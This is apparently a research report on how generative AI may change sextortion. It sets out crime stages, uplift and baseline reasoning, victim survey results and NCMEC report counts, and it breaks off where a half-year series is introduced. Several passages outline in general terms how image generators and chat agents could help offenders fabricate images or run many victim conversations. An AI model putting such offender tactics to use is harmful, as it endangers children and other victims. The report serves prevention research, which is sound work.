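# Measuring how generative AI changes sextortion

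## What sextortion is and where generative AI could change it

Sextortion, also known as sexual extortion, is blackmail in which someone threatens to share nude or sexual pictures or videos of a person unless that person meets a demand. Victims include both adults and children. Offenders range from former partners and classmates to organised criminal groups on another continent. Ray and Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reviewed 24 empirical studies of the crime and found broad agreement on three elements: a threat, intimate images that the offender threatens to share, and a demand.

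Sextortion involves a demand, which separates it from "revenge porn", where an offender publishes images to humiliate someone. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) explains in *Information and resources on sextortion* that the threat in sextortion often stays private because the offender wants something in return for silence.

The image need not be real. *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a US training sheet for police from NCJTC, covers images that are "real, stolen, or AI-generated". A fabricated image is an intimate image of a real person that someone has made or altered with software, with or without AI. Nudify tools are apps, bots or websites that turn an ordinary photo into a fabricated nude. *Sexual extortion trends and challenges*, a position statement from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, includes cases in which the offender has no image and is bluffing.

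### Two main forms and a smaller one

In financial sextortion, the offender demands money or gift cards. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), offenders commonly use a fake social media account to persuade a teenage boy to send a nude picture, then immediately start asking for money. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual exploitation. The hotline association INHOPE, in *What is financial sextortion?*, compares this form to an online scam, with no sexual motive behind it.

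In coercive sextortion, the offender demands more images or sexual acts, or demands that the victim stay in or return to a relationship. Michigan State University's *Exposed and Exploited* (2025) reports that, across sextortion as a whole, the offender is most often a partner, peer, friend or acquaintance of the victim, usually of about the same age. Research does not support the popular view that the typical offender is an adult stranger who targets children online, according to the report.

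An offender's demands are a clearer basis for classifying a case than the offender's motives. *Sexually Coerced Extortion*, by analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets child sexual abuse material (CSAM) taken offline, describes offenders who force girls to produce images to order and seem to enjoy the control, but who also sell the images. Classified by demand, this is coercive sextortion, because the offenders demand images from the girls, even though they later make money from them.

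The criminologists Roberta Liggett O'Malley and Karen Holt sorted 152 offenders into four groups, as MSUToday (2020) reported. Minor-focused offenders target under-18s, intimately violent offenders target current or former partners, and transnational offenders target strangers for money. The fourth group, cybercrime offenders, is defined by the use of techniques such as hacking. These differences matter for AI's effect on sextortion, because a tool that lets an organised group hold more conversations may not help a man who already has pictures of his ex-girlfriend.

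A smaller, sadistic form has emerged alongside these. Online groups obtain images of a child and use them to coerce the child into self-harming, hurting others or producing more abuse material. ConnectSafely's *A New Online Threat*, which summarises research by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, describes the motive as causing harm for its own sake. These offenders may introduce shocking material early instead of slowly building trust.

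### Five stages, and what AI could change at each

Criminologists often break an offence into a "crime script", a sequence of steps at which somebody might intervene. *Minor-focused sextortion by adult strangers* (O'Malley, Holt and colleagues, 2023) used news reports and court documents to identify five steps: preparation, entry, instrumental actions (chiefly getting the first images), commission of the crime and exit. A slightly different division is more useful for thinking about AI: contact, winning trust, getting an image, threat and demand, and payment or further demands. These stages best fit offences by strangers. An abusive partner already has the victim's trust and often the images too, so the offence can begin with the threat.

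At first contact, an offender needs a believable identity and people to approach. Image generators could supply pictures of people who do not exist, and conversational agents (AI systems that converse by text or voice, with or without a person directing them) could open many chats at once. *Romantic scheme for financial gain*, Garcia's account of O'Malley's recent research on male victims, mentions AI-generated avatars that trick people into thinking they are talking to a human.

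Winning a victim's trust takes the most conversation, so a conversational agent could in principle save an offender the most labour at this stage. The closest evidence comes from romance-baiting, a scam in which the offender fakes a relationship to get money from the victim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) points out that most of the scam is simple, friendly conversation with no obvious ill intent. A filter that looks for harmful text would have little to detect.

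There are two reasons to expect less from automating chat in sextortion. Financial sextortion can move very quickly from the first picture to the first demand, so there is less chat to automate than in a romance scam. Targets may also be getting warier. Cybercrime forum users quoted in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) think general exposure to automated content has made potential victims of romance fraud more suspicious.

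The case for a large change is easiest to make for the third stage, getting an image, because an image generator could remove the need for a real intimate picture. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares the crime before and after generative AI. In its example of the earlier crime, the offender and the victim meet on a dating platform, move to a messaging service and exchange explicit pictures before the blackmail starts. With generative AI, the offender needs a reference photo, which may be public, and a way to reach the victim.

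IWF's *New guidance for parents and carers* describes a case in which criminals took photos of pupils from a UK school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images from them, and tried to make the school pay to keep the images offline. The blackmail targeted an institution, and no child had sent anything to anyone.

Some cases also involve both real and fabricated images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes offenders who use a fabricated image to force a child to produce a real one, and others who only threaten to make a fake.

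In the fourth stage, threat and demand, victims comply because they cannot tell whether the offender is bluffing, according to MSUToday's report on the earlier research. A convincing fabricated image could make an otherwise empty threat credible, and a conversational agent could keep up the pressure on many victims at once. It is less clear how well a fake works as leverage, because the victim knows the picture is false but has to guess whether family and friends would believe it.

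Paying seldom ends the extortion. Ray and Henry found that compliance often led to escalating threats and further demands. Wyss and colleagues know of no effect of generative AI on the stage at which the offender requests payment, and an image generator would probably add little to the transfer of money. A conversational agent could perhaps reduce the effort of demanding more from someone who has already paid.

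Wyss and colleagues argue that offenders who skip the courtship are also harder to trace, because they send fewer messages on fewer platforms and so have fewer chances to make an identifying mistake. They base this on worked scenarios, not on a comparison of solved and unsolved cases. If the effect is real, a count of victims would miss it.

### Scale and dynamics

"AI is making sextortion worse" can refer to the scale of sextortion or to its dynamics. Scale means how many people offenders target, how many of those they threaten, and how many come to harm. Dynamics means how fast a case moves, what tactics offenders use, whom they pick, and how their demands grow.

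The number of victims and the kind of case can change independently. If a group replaces its human chat operators with software but keeps the same script, more people may receive threats while each case looks the same as before. If the same group starts fabricating pictures instead of coaxing them out of teenagers, the number of victims might stay flat while the kind of victim changes. People who have never sent a nude picture would then be at risk, and advice not to send one would offer less protection.

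The three counts within scale can come apart too. Fabricated images could multiply the threats an offender is able to make. If people pay less often when they know the picture is fake, the number who lose money would rise by less than the number threatened, and might even fall. (They could still be badly frightened, which is a harm in itself.)

### Uplift and baseline

The baseline is what an offender could achieve with the means already available, without the AI system under test. Uplift is how much more the same offender achieves with that system.

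Suppose a woman receives a letter from her landlord in a language she cannot read. She could understand it in two minutes with a chatbot, three minutes with a free translation website, or an hour with a paper dictionary. The uplift from the chatbot is 58 minutes compared with the dictionary, but only one minute compared with the website. The right comparison is with whichever of the two she would have used without the chatbot.

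For fabricated images, too, the gain from generative AI depends on the baseline. A modern image generator is a large improvement on editing photos by hand, which Wyss and colleagues say takes a long time and considerable skill. But *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) traces easy face-swapping and nudifying software back to 2017, some of it usable within minutes by people with no technical background. The gain over those tools is smaller and would lie mostly in realism. The baseline is different again if the offender would otherwise have bluffed or talked the victim into sending a real picture.

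Research on the subject has often left this comparison out. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examined how earlier work on AI misuse dealt with marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology. One study it reviewed had documented growing use of services that make fabricated intimate images, but had not compared the risk from the new models with that from older tools such as photo editors.

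*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. In this report, uplift can therefore be zero or negative. The same guidelines note that people use "baseline" both for an earlier measurement of the same participants and for a comparison group without AI, and only a randomised comparison group supports a claim about cause. It is also hard to decide which tools that group should have. Uplift studies of chemical and biological weapons risk often give it ordinary internet access, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, cautions that this may not reproduce a realistic baseline.

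### Why the causal question is hard

Sextortion predates generative AI. In 2016, Brookings' *Sextortion* described a crime that often required no more than "malicious guile". Ray and Henry recount that police and online safety agencies were reporting steep growth by the end of 2022, when the first popular image generators and chatbots had only just reached the public. These tools probably did not drive that early rise, but they could account for some of the growth since, in addition to the causes that already existed.

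The records barely allow a clean comparison of sextortion before and after generative AI. NCMEC began tracking financial sextortion only in 2022 (NCMEC, 2026), so its series has almost no earlier years for comparison. Older nudifying software makes it even harder to say when the "after" period begins.

A rise in sextortion figures could also reflect other changes over the same years. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required online platforms to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion, and NCMEC says the law affected the growth in those reports. AP's *As teen sextortion surges* (2026) reports that some recent changes by the platforms are making young people more vulnerable.

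Victims cannot settle the matter either, because they often do not know whether the offender used AI. The British service Report Remove lets children mark an image of themselves as "faked", but the mark records what the child believes and also covers ordinary photo editing, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). A child who never posed for a picture at least knows that something is wrong with it, but someone who chatted with a stranger may have no way to tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

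Even if we knew for certain that an offender used AI, we would not know what they would have done without it. Canada's national tipline has reported that people are using AI to make sexual fakes of children and extort them for money, according to Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*. This establishes that the practice exists, but not whether those offenders would otherwise have found another way to blackmail the same children, or different ones.

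No single kind of evidence gets around all these obstacles. Each can answer some questions and is weak on others.

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of victims and offenders | How common the crime is, including cases nobody reports | Respondents may not know whether AI played a part |
| Reports to hotlines, regulators and police | What is rising, and among whom | Reporting rules and habits change |
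| Case files, victims' posts and interviews with offenders | How cases unfold, stage by stage | The cases that surface may be unusual |
| Documented cases of AI use | Whether offenders use these tools, and for what | Little on how often, or on what they would have done otherwise |
| Studies of image generators and fabricated images | What the tools can make, and how convincing it is | Little on whether victims comply |
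| Experiments with conversational agents | Whether an agent can win trust or change behaviour | Volunteers in a study are not victims under threat |
| Trends and natural experiments | Whether the crime shifted when access to a tool changed | Several causes may move together |
| Uplift evaluations of AI models | How much a given model adds to a given baseline | A test task only stands in for the crime |

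## Surveys of victims and offenders

Many victims of sextortion never contact the police or a hotline, and some tell nobody. A survey can still count them if they are willing to report the experience in their answers. Surveys also give a rate, because researchers know how many people answered "no" as well as "yes".

Recent estimates of sextortion rates among teenagers range from 6% to 20%, and much of that spread probably does not reflect differences in how common the crime is.

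### The Australian adolescent survey

The Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, ran one of the most detailed recent surveys in mid-2024. The survey, described in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 from commercial online panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys in return for rewards. The main question was whether anyone had ever threatened to share an intimate image of them unless they met a demand, such as one for money or photos.

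The answer was yes for 220 people, or 11.3%. Young women (12.1%), young men (10.1%) and trans or gender-diverse respondents (12.0%) reported similar rates.

Among respondents who had ever shared intimate material with someone, 25.1% had experienced sextortion, compared with 6.1% of those who had not. Because the second group was much larger, these rates imply that about two in five victims had never shared intimate material. Offenders must have threatened these victims with something other than an image they had sent.

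The first threat came less than a day after first contact for 45.9% of victims, and within three hours for 28.6%. Young men were much more likely than young women to receive a threat within a day (62.2% against 36.6%). A conversational agent would save an offender little labour in a three-hour exchange with one victim, although it could run many such exchanges at once. One victim in five reported a gap of more than a month. An agent could in principle save more labour in those cases, but in some of them the offender is a partner or friend who needs no help starting a conversation.

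About half of the victims (50.5%) received a demand for money, a gift card or something else of financial value, and 43.6% received a demand for more intimate material. About one in ten received both. Among male victims, 79.3% received financial demands and 18.3% received demands for intimate material, compared with 33.6% and 59.5% of female victims.

One victim in five complied. More victims sent intimate material (15.5% of all victims) than money (5.0%) or a gift card (3.6%), even though financial demands were more common. If people complied only with demands they had received, roughly 35% of those asked for images sent some, and roughly 18% of those asked for money or goods sent something of value. Of the 20 people who sent something of value, 13 sent $50 or less.

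These numbers suggest that financial sextortion of teenagers depends on reaching many targets, since most pay nothing and the rest pay little. Anything that makes each attempt cheaper or easier would help these offenders more than it would help someone threatening an ex-girlfriend.

### What "digitally manipulated" can mean

In this survey, 41.4% of victims said the offender used digitally manipulated material, 50.9% said the material was not manipulated, and 6.8% did not know. These are the survey's most directly relevant figures on AI.

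The 41.4% figure comes from 220 people, so chance alone could move it by several percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.414 × 0.586 / 220), or about 3.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 48%. This calculation assumes a random sample, but the panel was made up of volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger. Wolbers and colleagues caution against generalising from their panel to the wider community, though they think their prevalence figure is probably close to the national one for this age group.

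A bigger problem is that "manipulated" covers more than AI-generated images. A victim could truthfully use the word for an image from a nudify tool, a face pasted onto another body with an ordinary photo editor, or a real nude picture that someone had cropped or retouched. Wolbers and colleagues report no question about AI, so the survey cannot separate these cases, and its result does not show that two in five victims faced AI-generated images.

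The breakdown by type of offender is a hint that the answers mix different kinds of cases. Among victims who knew the offender only online, 47.2% reported manipulated material, compared with 32.0% of those who had met the offender in person. Some of the offenders in the second group may be classmates with a nudify tool. Others are probably former partners who already had real pictures and little need to fabricate any. In those cases, the manipulation may have been an edit to a real image.

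### How young Americans describe the images and the demands

Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) reports on a US survey that asked explicitly about AI. In autumn 2024, Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, recruiting the minors through their caregivers. It asked whether anyone had ever threatened to share a sexual image of them "in order to make you do something", and specified that the image could be real or fake. Respondents over 18 answered about the time before they turned 18. Overall, 24% said yes. Among those aged 13 to 17, 20% did.

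Thorn then asked the 285 victims how the offender had obtained the image, and let them choose more than one answer:

| How the offender got the image | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Recorded or screenshotted it without consent | 44% |
| Used someone else's photo and said it was the victim | 23% |
| Got it from another person | 13% |
| Used AI to make a deepfake nude of the victim | 13% |
| Hacked a device or account | 12% |
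| Victim not sure | 10% |

Thorn uses "deepfake nude" to mean a realistic fabricated image. In a separate question, 44% said the offender had threatened them with an image they had knowingly shared.

Thorn's 13% for AI has a sampling range of about 9% to 17%, far below the Australian 41.4%. The two results are compatible because the Australian figure covers any digital manipulation, while Thorn's covers only fakes that the victim believed came from AI. Thorn's respondents were also younger on average at the time of the offence and lived in a different country. Thorn's figure is the better estimate of how often victims believe AI made the picture.

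The answer above it in the table shows that more victims faced another person's photo, passed off as theirs, than faced an AI fake. An offender with no real image therefore already had an easy substitute, and the baseline for measuring what nudify tools add should include it.

#### How the demands progressed

Victims in Thorn's survey reported a wider range of demands than the Australian victims, partly because Thorn gave them a longer list to choose from. The most common demand was for more sexual images (39%), followed by meeting in person (31%) and staying in or returning to a relationship (25%). Offenders demanded money from 22% of victims overall, including 36% of boys and men and 13% of girls and women. They also demanded sexual images of somebody else, such as a friend or sibling, from 17% of victims.

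Thorn instead measured speed from when the offender got the image. Of the 124 victims who had knowingly shared one, 17% said they were threatened within a day and 37% within a week. Among those who knew the offender only online, 29% were threatened within a day, compared with 7% of those who knew the offender offline.

This is slower than the Australian pattern, even though the Australian survey measured from an earlier point, first contact. The mix of cases may explain the difference, since half of the Australian victims received a financial demand, and Thorn's timing question excluded everyone whose image came from a recording, a fake or another person. Neither survey supports a single typical speed for sextortion.

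Most victims (72%) said the offender threatened to distribute the images or personal information, and 37% reported threats of stalking or physical harm. Nearly a quarter (24%) said the offender threatened to impersonate them by creating fake accounts or fake nude photos, but only 1% said that anyone had done so. An offender can threaten to make a fake without having the software to do it, though the threat works better if the victim has heard that such software exists.

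#### Compliance and what came after it

Among the same victims, 18% sent more sexual images of themselves, 14% met the offender in person, 14% stayed in or returned to a relationship, 10% sent sexual images of someone else and 7% paid. Girls and women were about twice as likely as boys and men to send more images (23% compared with 11%). About 15% of victims physically hurt themselves.

Thorn reports that a majority of victims took a harmful action in response, while the Australian survey found a compliance rate of 20%. Most of the gap comes from what each survey counted. Thorn listed nine responses, including returning to a relationship and self-harm, while the Australian figure covers only sending something to the offender. Results were similar on the items both surveys measured, with 18% and 15.5% of victims sending more images, and 7% and 5% sending money.

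Thorn reports how many victims complied and how many knew of a threat that the offender had carried out, but does not link the two, so its figures can't show whether complying made things better or worse. Overall, 17% of victims knew of a threat that had been carried out, compared with about half in an earlier survey of people aged 18 to 25, which Ray and Henry include in their review. In Thorn's survey, the proportion was 33% among victims who knew the offender offline and 8% among those who did not.

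In a Canadian analysis of posts on a Reddit forum for sextortion victims, offenders asked for more money in 93% of the cases where victims paid. This is the most direct figure in Ray and Henry's review on what happens after payment. The true rate is probably lower, because people whose offender took the money and vanished have less reason to post on such a forum. There is no comparable figure from a general sample.

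### How many young people have fabricated images of themselves

Someone can make a fake nude of a teenager without ever using it for blackmail. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6% of the same 1,200 respondents said someone had used technology to create deepfake nudes of them. The rate reached 10% among boys aged 13 and 14 and among women aged 18 to 20. Only 146 respondents were boys aged 13 and 14, so the true rate for that group could easily be 5% or 15%, and Thorn calls for further investigation before anyone relies on the figure.

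Comparing the two Thorn reports gives a rough idea of how often fakes are used for blackmail. About 37 respondents said an offender had threatened them with an AI fake before they turned 18, and 82 said somebody had made a fake of them at any age. So perhaps fewer than half of the young people who knew of a fake had been extorted with one. Thorn thinks the 6% is likely an undercount, because many people never learn that a fake of them exists. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the image, while a classmate who makes one for his own use has good reason to keep it secret. The true share of fakes used for blackmail is therefore probably even lower.

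Thorn asked again in November and December 2025, surveying 1,003 people aged 9 to 17 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). In this survey, 4% of teenagers said somebody had made deepfake nudes of them, compared with 6% in 2024. The drop is within the range of chance, and the samples differ, but the two surveys show no large increase in teenagers reporting fakes. The share of teenagers who admitted to making a deepfake nude of someone else was 2%, the same as the year before.

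### One organisation, two very different rates

Only 4% of respondents in the newer Thorn survey had ever experienced sextortion, compared with 24% in the earlier one. The newer survey included children as young as 9, but a large gap remains among those aged 13 to 17, from 20% in autumn 2024 to 6% in late 2025.

The same organisation asked nearly the same question of the same age group, but its 2024 and 2025 figures differ by a factor of three. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because it gives a range of only about 17% to 23% for the 2024 figure and 4% to 8% for the 2025 figure. The true lifetime rate can hardly have fallen that much in a year either.

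Thorn suggests that respondents' ages, the order of the questions and guesses about the extortionist's motives may all have affected the result. Question order is a plausible explanation. In a 2023 survey, Thorn put the question near the end and found a rate of 6% among those aged 9 to 17. In the 2024 survey, which was about online sexual threats, the question came near the start and the rate was much higher. People who have just read several screens on other subjects may interpret "threatened to share a sexual image" more narrowly, or may be tired.

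The best candidate for evidence that sextortion has risen is a series of surveys by the US criminologists Justin Patchin and Sameer Hinduja, who have been asking teenagers about it since 2016. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* reports that 5% of about 5,000 middle and high school students had experienced it in 2016, and 5.3% in 2019. In May 2025, the figure was 15.4% among 3,500 people aged 13 to 17.

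| Survey | Who answered | Ever experienced sextortion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying Research Center, 2016 | About 5,000 US school students | 5% |
| Cyberbullying Research Center, 2019 | US school students | 5.3% |
| Wolbers and colleagues, mid-2024 | 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18 | 11.3% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 724 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 20% |
| Cyberbullying Research Center, May 2025 | 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 15.4% |
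| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 6% |

A threefold rise measured by the same researchers is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence of the cause. Between 2019 and 2025, organised financial sextortion grew from about late 2021, the first popular image generators and chatbots came out in 2022, and extensive publicity taught teenagers to recognise and name the crime. The series has no measurement between those years that could separate the effects of these developments.

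In the 2025 survey, victims were nine times as likely as other teenagers to have seriously thought about suicide. One survey cannot establish whether the sextortion or the suicidal thoughts came first, and teenagers who are already struggling may be easier to target.

### Girls or boys, partners or strangers

For years, the best-known surveys described sextortion as a crime against girls, committed mostly by people they knew. Newer surveys find that boys are about as likely as girls to be victims, and that more of the offenders are people the victim has never met. Ray and Henry searched for studies in August 2023 and found four in which victims were more likely to be boys or men, two in which they were more likely to be girls or women, and others that found no difference.

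Part of the disagreement comes from who was in the sample. In 2016 Janis Wolak and David Finkelhor published a survey of 1,631 sextortion victims aged 18 to 25 who had chosen to take part. 83% of them were women, and 59% knew the offender in person. If women are more willing than men to answer a survey for sextortion victims, such a sample will be mostly female whatever the true ratio is. Because the survey included only victims, it also cannot be used to calculate a rate for either sex. Patchin and Hinduja surveyed a general sample of school students and found that 5.8% of boys and 4.1% of girls had experienced sextortion.

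But self-selection cannot be the whole explanation. Finkelhor and two colleagues later surveyed 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28, split evenly between men and women, about their childhoods. They also found that most victims were female and that few offenders (13.6%) were people the victim had met only online. The timing probably matters, because they published the results in 2022, and a 28-year-old was describing an adolescence well before financial sextortion took off.

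In the Australian survey, the difference between young men and young women depends on the period measured. Over a lifetime, young women reported slightly more sextortion than young men. But 41.5% of the male victims said it had happened in the past 12 months, compared with 19.1% of the female victims. That is about 4.2% of all the young men surveyed and 2.3% of all the young women, so the past-year rate was nearly twice as high for young men.

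Counting incidents instead of people would raise the female share, because more of the female victims (38.2%, against 23.2% of male victims) had experienced sextortion more than once. Reports to hotlines come overwhelmingly from boys and men.

The share of offenders whom victims know only online has probably risen, too. It was 64.6% in the Australian survey and 61% in Thorn's 2024 survey, compared with 27.2% in Patchin and Hinduja's early work. Wolbers and colleagues think this could reflect a real increase, but point out that the surveys covered different countries and ages.

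Comparisons of demands over time are often made with too little care. Thorn compares the 22% for financial demands in its 2024 survey with 9% in the 2016 survey by Wolak and Finkelhor and 7% in its own 2017 survey, but warns that the figures are not directly comparable. A large part of the reason is that women made up 83% and 91% of the two older samples. Among girls and women in the 2024 survey, 13% received financial demands, a much smaller increase. The older surveys included too few men to show how often boys received such demands at the time.

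### LGBTQ+ people

The surveys consistently found higher rates of victimisation among sexual minorities, even though their overall rates differed. This was true of every study in Ray and Henry's review that examined sexual orientation. In one of them, 9.0% of sexual minority adolescents had experienced sextortion, compared with 3.4% of heterosexual adolescents. The Australian figures were 16.0% and 10.4%. Thorn found 36% and 18% among teenagers in 2024, and 13% and 3% among minors in 2025, although each of those LGBTQ+ groups had 80 members or fewer.

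LGBTQ+ victims in Thorn's 2024 survey were also twice as likely as other victims to know that the offender had carried out a threat (26% against 13%). Fabricated images do not seem to explain their higher risk. Only 7% of LGBTQ+ victims reported an AI fake, compared with 16% of other victims, and more of them had knowingly shared the image that the offender used. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is consistent with offenders exploiting real images and victims' fear of exposure.

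Other differences are as large but get less attention. In the Australian survey, 18.7% of adolescents with a long-term health condition had experienced sextortion, double the rate among those without one. Young people who report one kind of online sexual harm also tend to report others. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 67% of teenagers who had made or shared deepfake nudes or had experienced sextortion also reported another online sexual interaction, such as a request for nudes.

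### Adults, and people who admit to making threats

Before 2024, research on adults was scattered. In their review, Ray and Henry found victimisation rates of 4.0% to 18.7% across five studies of adults and 2.6% to 5.0% across three studies of youth. (The abstract gives 0.7% as the bottom of the youth range, but the review's table lists that number as a rate of offending.) Adults have had more years to become victims, and some of the adult surveys did not exclude experiences from childhood.

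*Sextortion: Prevalence and correlates in 10 countries* (Henry and Umbach, 2024) is the largest survey so far, with 16,693 respondents spread equally across the ten countries. It found that 14.5% had experienced someone threatening to share intimate images of them, and 4.8% admitted to making such a threat. Both figures could include threats made purely out of spite, without any demand, so the rate of sextortion in the strict sense may be lower. A Google grant paid for the research, according to Zheng, in *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*, and Umbach works at Google.

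The New Daily's *Young men are reporting high levels of sextortion* (2024) reported that almost 16% of the Australian respondents were victims, among the highest rates in the ten countries, along with the United States, Mexico and South Korea. Younger adults had higher rates, and Thorn cites the same survey for a figure of 22% among people aged 18 to 24.

In 2026 the figure of one in seven was reported again as an Australian finding. It came from *New study shows one in seven people have been victims of sextortion*, an article by the Australian researchers Henry, Ray and Stevens. The article describes a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 14.5% were victims and 4.8% were perpetrators. Those numbers match the 2024 paper to the decimal, so this is almost certainly the same survey. The figure is not a rate for Australia, and it does not show any change since 2024. The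 headline adds that AI is making sextortion worse, and the article argues that AI helps offenders write convincing messages, work in other languages and manage many conversations. These are reasonable arguments about what the tools can do, but the article gives no survey result to support them.

Henry and colleagues also report that the most common perpetrator in the ten-country survey was a current or former partner, and that men, younger people and LGBTQ+ people were more likely both to experience sextortion and to admit to committing it. Most of the admitted perpetrators had also been victims. In one study of teenagers in Ray and Henry's review, half of the victims admitted to threatening someone, and two thirds of those who admitted it were also victims. Some of these may be couples or classmates threatening each other.

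Surveys of offenders barely capture professionals, who have the most to gain from automation with AI. The surveys reach members of the public who are willing to confess on an online form. A man who runs fifty fake profiles from an office on another continent is unlikely to be on the panel, and if he were, he would count as one perpetrator, the same as a teenager who once threatened a girlfriend. The 4.8% therefore describes mainly offenders who are partners or peers of their victims.

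Adult surveys, too, need separate questions about fabricated images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), again covering more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, treats creating intimate images without consent and threatening to share them as forms of one wider abuse. An adult can experience either without the other, so the share of adults who have had images fabricated does not show how many were extorted with them.

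### What victims cannot tell a survey about AI

Teenagers have trouble recognising AI even in pictures. When Thorn asked them in late 2025 whether they had ever seen a deepfake nude of another young person, 7% said yes and 13% were not sure. Someone may also mistake a competent photo edit for AI, or insist that a real picture is fake because that is less embarrassing.

AI-written text is even harder to measure, and neither Wolbers and colleagues nor Thorn report asking victims whether a program had written the offender's messages. Thorn's closest question was whether the offender had lied about who they were. Among victims who knew the offender only online, 45% thought so and 20% were not sure. Human scammers and conversational agents would both be expected to use false identities, so the answers cannot be used to tell them apart. Even if agents had replaced humans in half of all sextortion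 chats last year, these surveys would have produced much the same results.

In Thorn's survey, 13% of victims faced an AI fake. Without AI, some of them would have faced a borrowed photo or a bluff instead, and others would not have been sextorted. The first group would have been victims anyway, although a more convincing picture may have frightened them more. The second group is the increase in victims due to AI, but victims cannot know which group they belong to.

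Generative AI is also a problem for surveys, because automated agents can now fill in online questionnaires. A few hundred fake respondents could badly distort the estimate of something that happens to 4% of people. For its latest survey, Thorn used software to block these agents, included trick questions to catch them, and manually reviewed written answers every day.

Repeating one of Thorn's 2024 questions every year, with the same wording and at the same point in the questionnaire, would fix some of these problems. The question is about how the offender got the image, and it already separates AI fakes from borrowed photos, secret recordings and hacked accounts. With yearly answers, researchers could see whether AI fakes are replacing borrowed photos or adding victims whom nobody could have threatened before.

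## Reports to hotlines, regulators and police

Surveys estimate how many people have ever experienced sextortion. Hotlines, regulators and police can count cases month by month, so most claims that the crime is growing rest on their figures. But a case is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. A count can therefore rise because offenders are more active, more victims come forward, or a company has started looking for cases.

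Most cases never reach a hotline. The US has roughly 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so even the lowest recent survey estimate, 6%, would mean more than a million victims among them alone. The CyberTipline has received about 150,000 reports of financial sextortion worldwide since the start of 2023. Surveys also count coercive sextortion, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

### How a report reaches the CyberTipline

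Anyone can report to the CyberTipline through a web form or by phone, but nearly all reports come from online companies. In 2025 companies filed 21,181,300 reports and the public filed 170,193, according to NCMEC.

US law requires a company to report suspected CSAM, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking when it learns of them. The law does not require the company to look for them, as Coffren (2025) told a US Senate committee on behalf of NCMEC in *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*. A company usually finds out when a user complains or its own software flags an image or a chat. Its moderators assess the case and send NCMEC what they have, which may be a full chat log or a two-sentence summary. NCMEC's staff then sort the report by type, check for a child in immediate danger, and pass it to police where the offender or the child seems to be. In 2025,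 more than 10% of the companies' reports contained too little information to determine that location.

Five companies filed over 75% of all reports in 2025. More than 2,000 have registered to report, but just over 300 did so that year. Sextortion reports are similarly concentrated. Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), a study done with NCMEC, found that companies filed 85% of sextortion reports between 2020 and 2023, and that Instagram filed most of those.

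One company's backlog can therefore look like a change in crime. Sextortion reports from Instagram and Facebook dipped in May 2023 and recovered by August. Over the same months, the typical delay between an incident and the report grew to more than a month, so Thorn thinks slower processing probably caused the dip. Companies also differ in how much they report. Members of the public mentioned Snapchat almost as often as Instagram in their own sextortion reports, but Snapchat filed about a quarter as many reports as Instagram.

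### Financial sextortion reports since 2023

| Period | Financial sextortion reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 26,718 |
| 2024 | Over 36,000 |
| 2025 | Over 50,000 |
| 2026, to August | Over 40,000 |

The first figure comes from NCMEC's *Where is Sextortion Happening?* (2024) and the next two from NCMEC's June 2026 release. The latest comes from FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), which reports that 2026 is on course to be the worst year so far. At that pace, the full-year total would be between 60,000 and 69,000, depending on whether the count stopped at the beginning or end of August.

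NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, 37% more than the year before. It received more than 80,000 reports of sextortion of all kinds that year, so financial cases made up roughly five in eight. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the US who have died by suicide after financial sextortion.

These totals can change after the year ends. In December 2025 Coffren gave the 2024 figure as more than 33,000. By June 2026 NCMEC had raised it to more than 36,000, perhaps because analysts were still classifying older reports. Growth from 2023 to 2024 is 24% with the first figure and 35% with the second.

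### What the REPORT Act did to the counts

Until the REPORT Act passed in May 2024, companies had to report CSAM but could choose whether to report child sex trafficking or online enticement, which includes sextortion.

Reports of child trafficking show how much a legal change can raise a count without a similar rise in the crime. They increased about tenfold, from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC describes the new numbers as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had been under-reporting. Reports of online enticement rose from about 187,000 in 2023 to 546,000 in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2025, and Coffren attributes the recent increase largely to the Act.

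Reports of financial sextortion nearly doubled over the same two years. The Act probably affected them less because Instagram, the largest source, was already reporting sextortion in large numbers before it was required to. Quoting the 158% rise in enticement reports in 2025 as a rise in sextortion overstates the growth in financial cases about fourfold.

The Act may still have had some effect on financial sextortion. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gives figures for the first halves of 2024 and 2025, and subtracting them from the annual totals gives a rough series by half-year:

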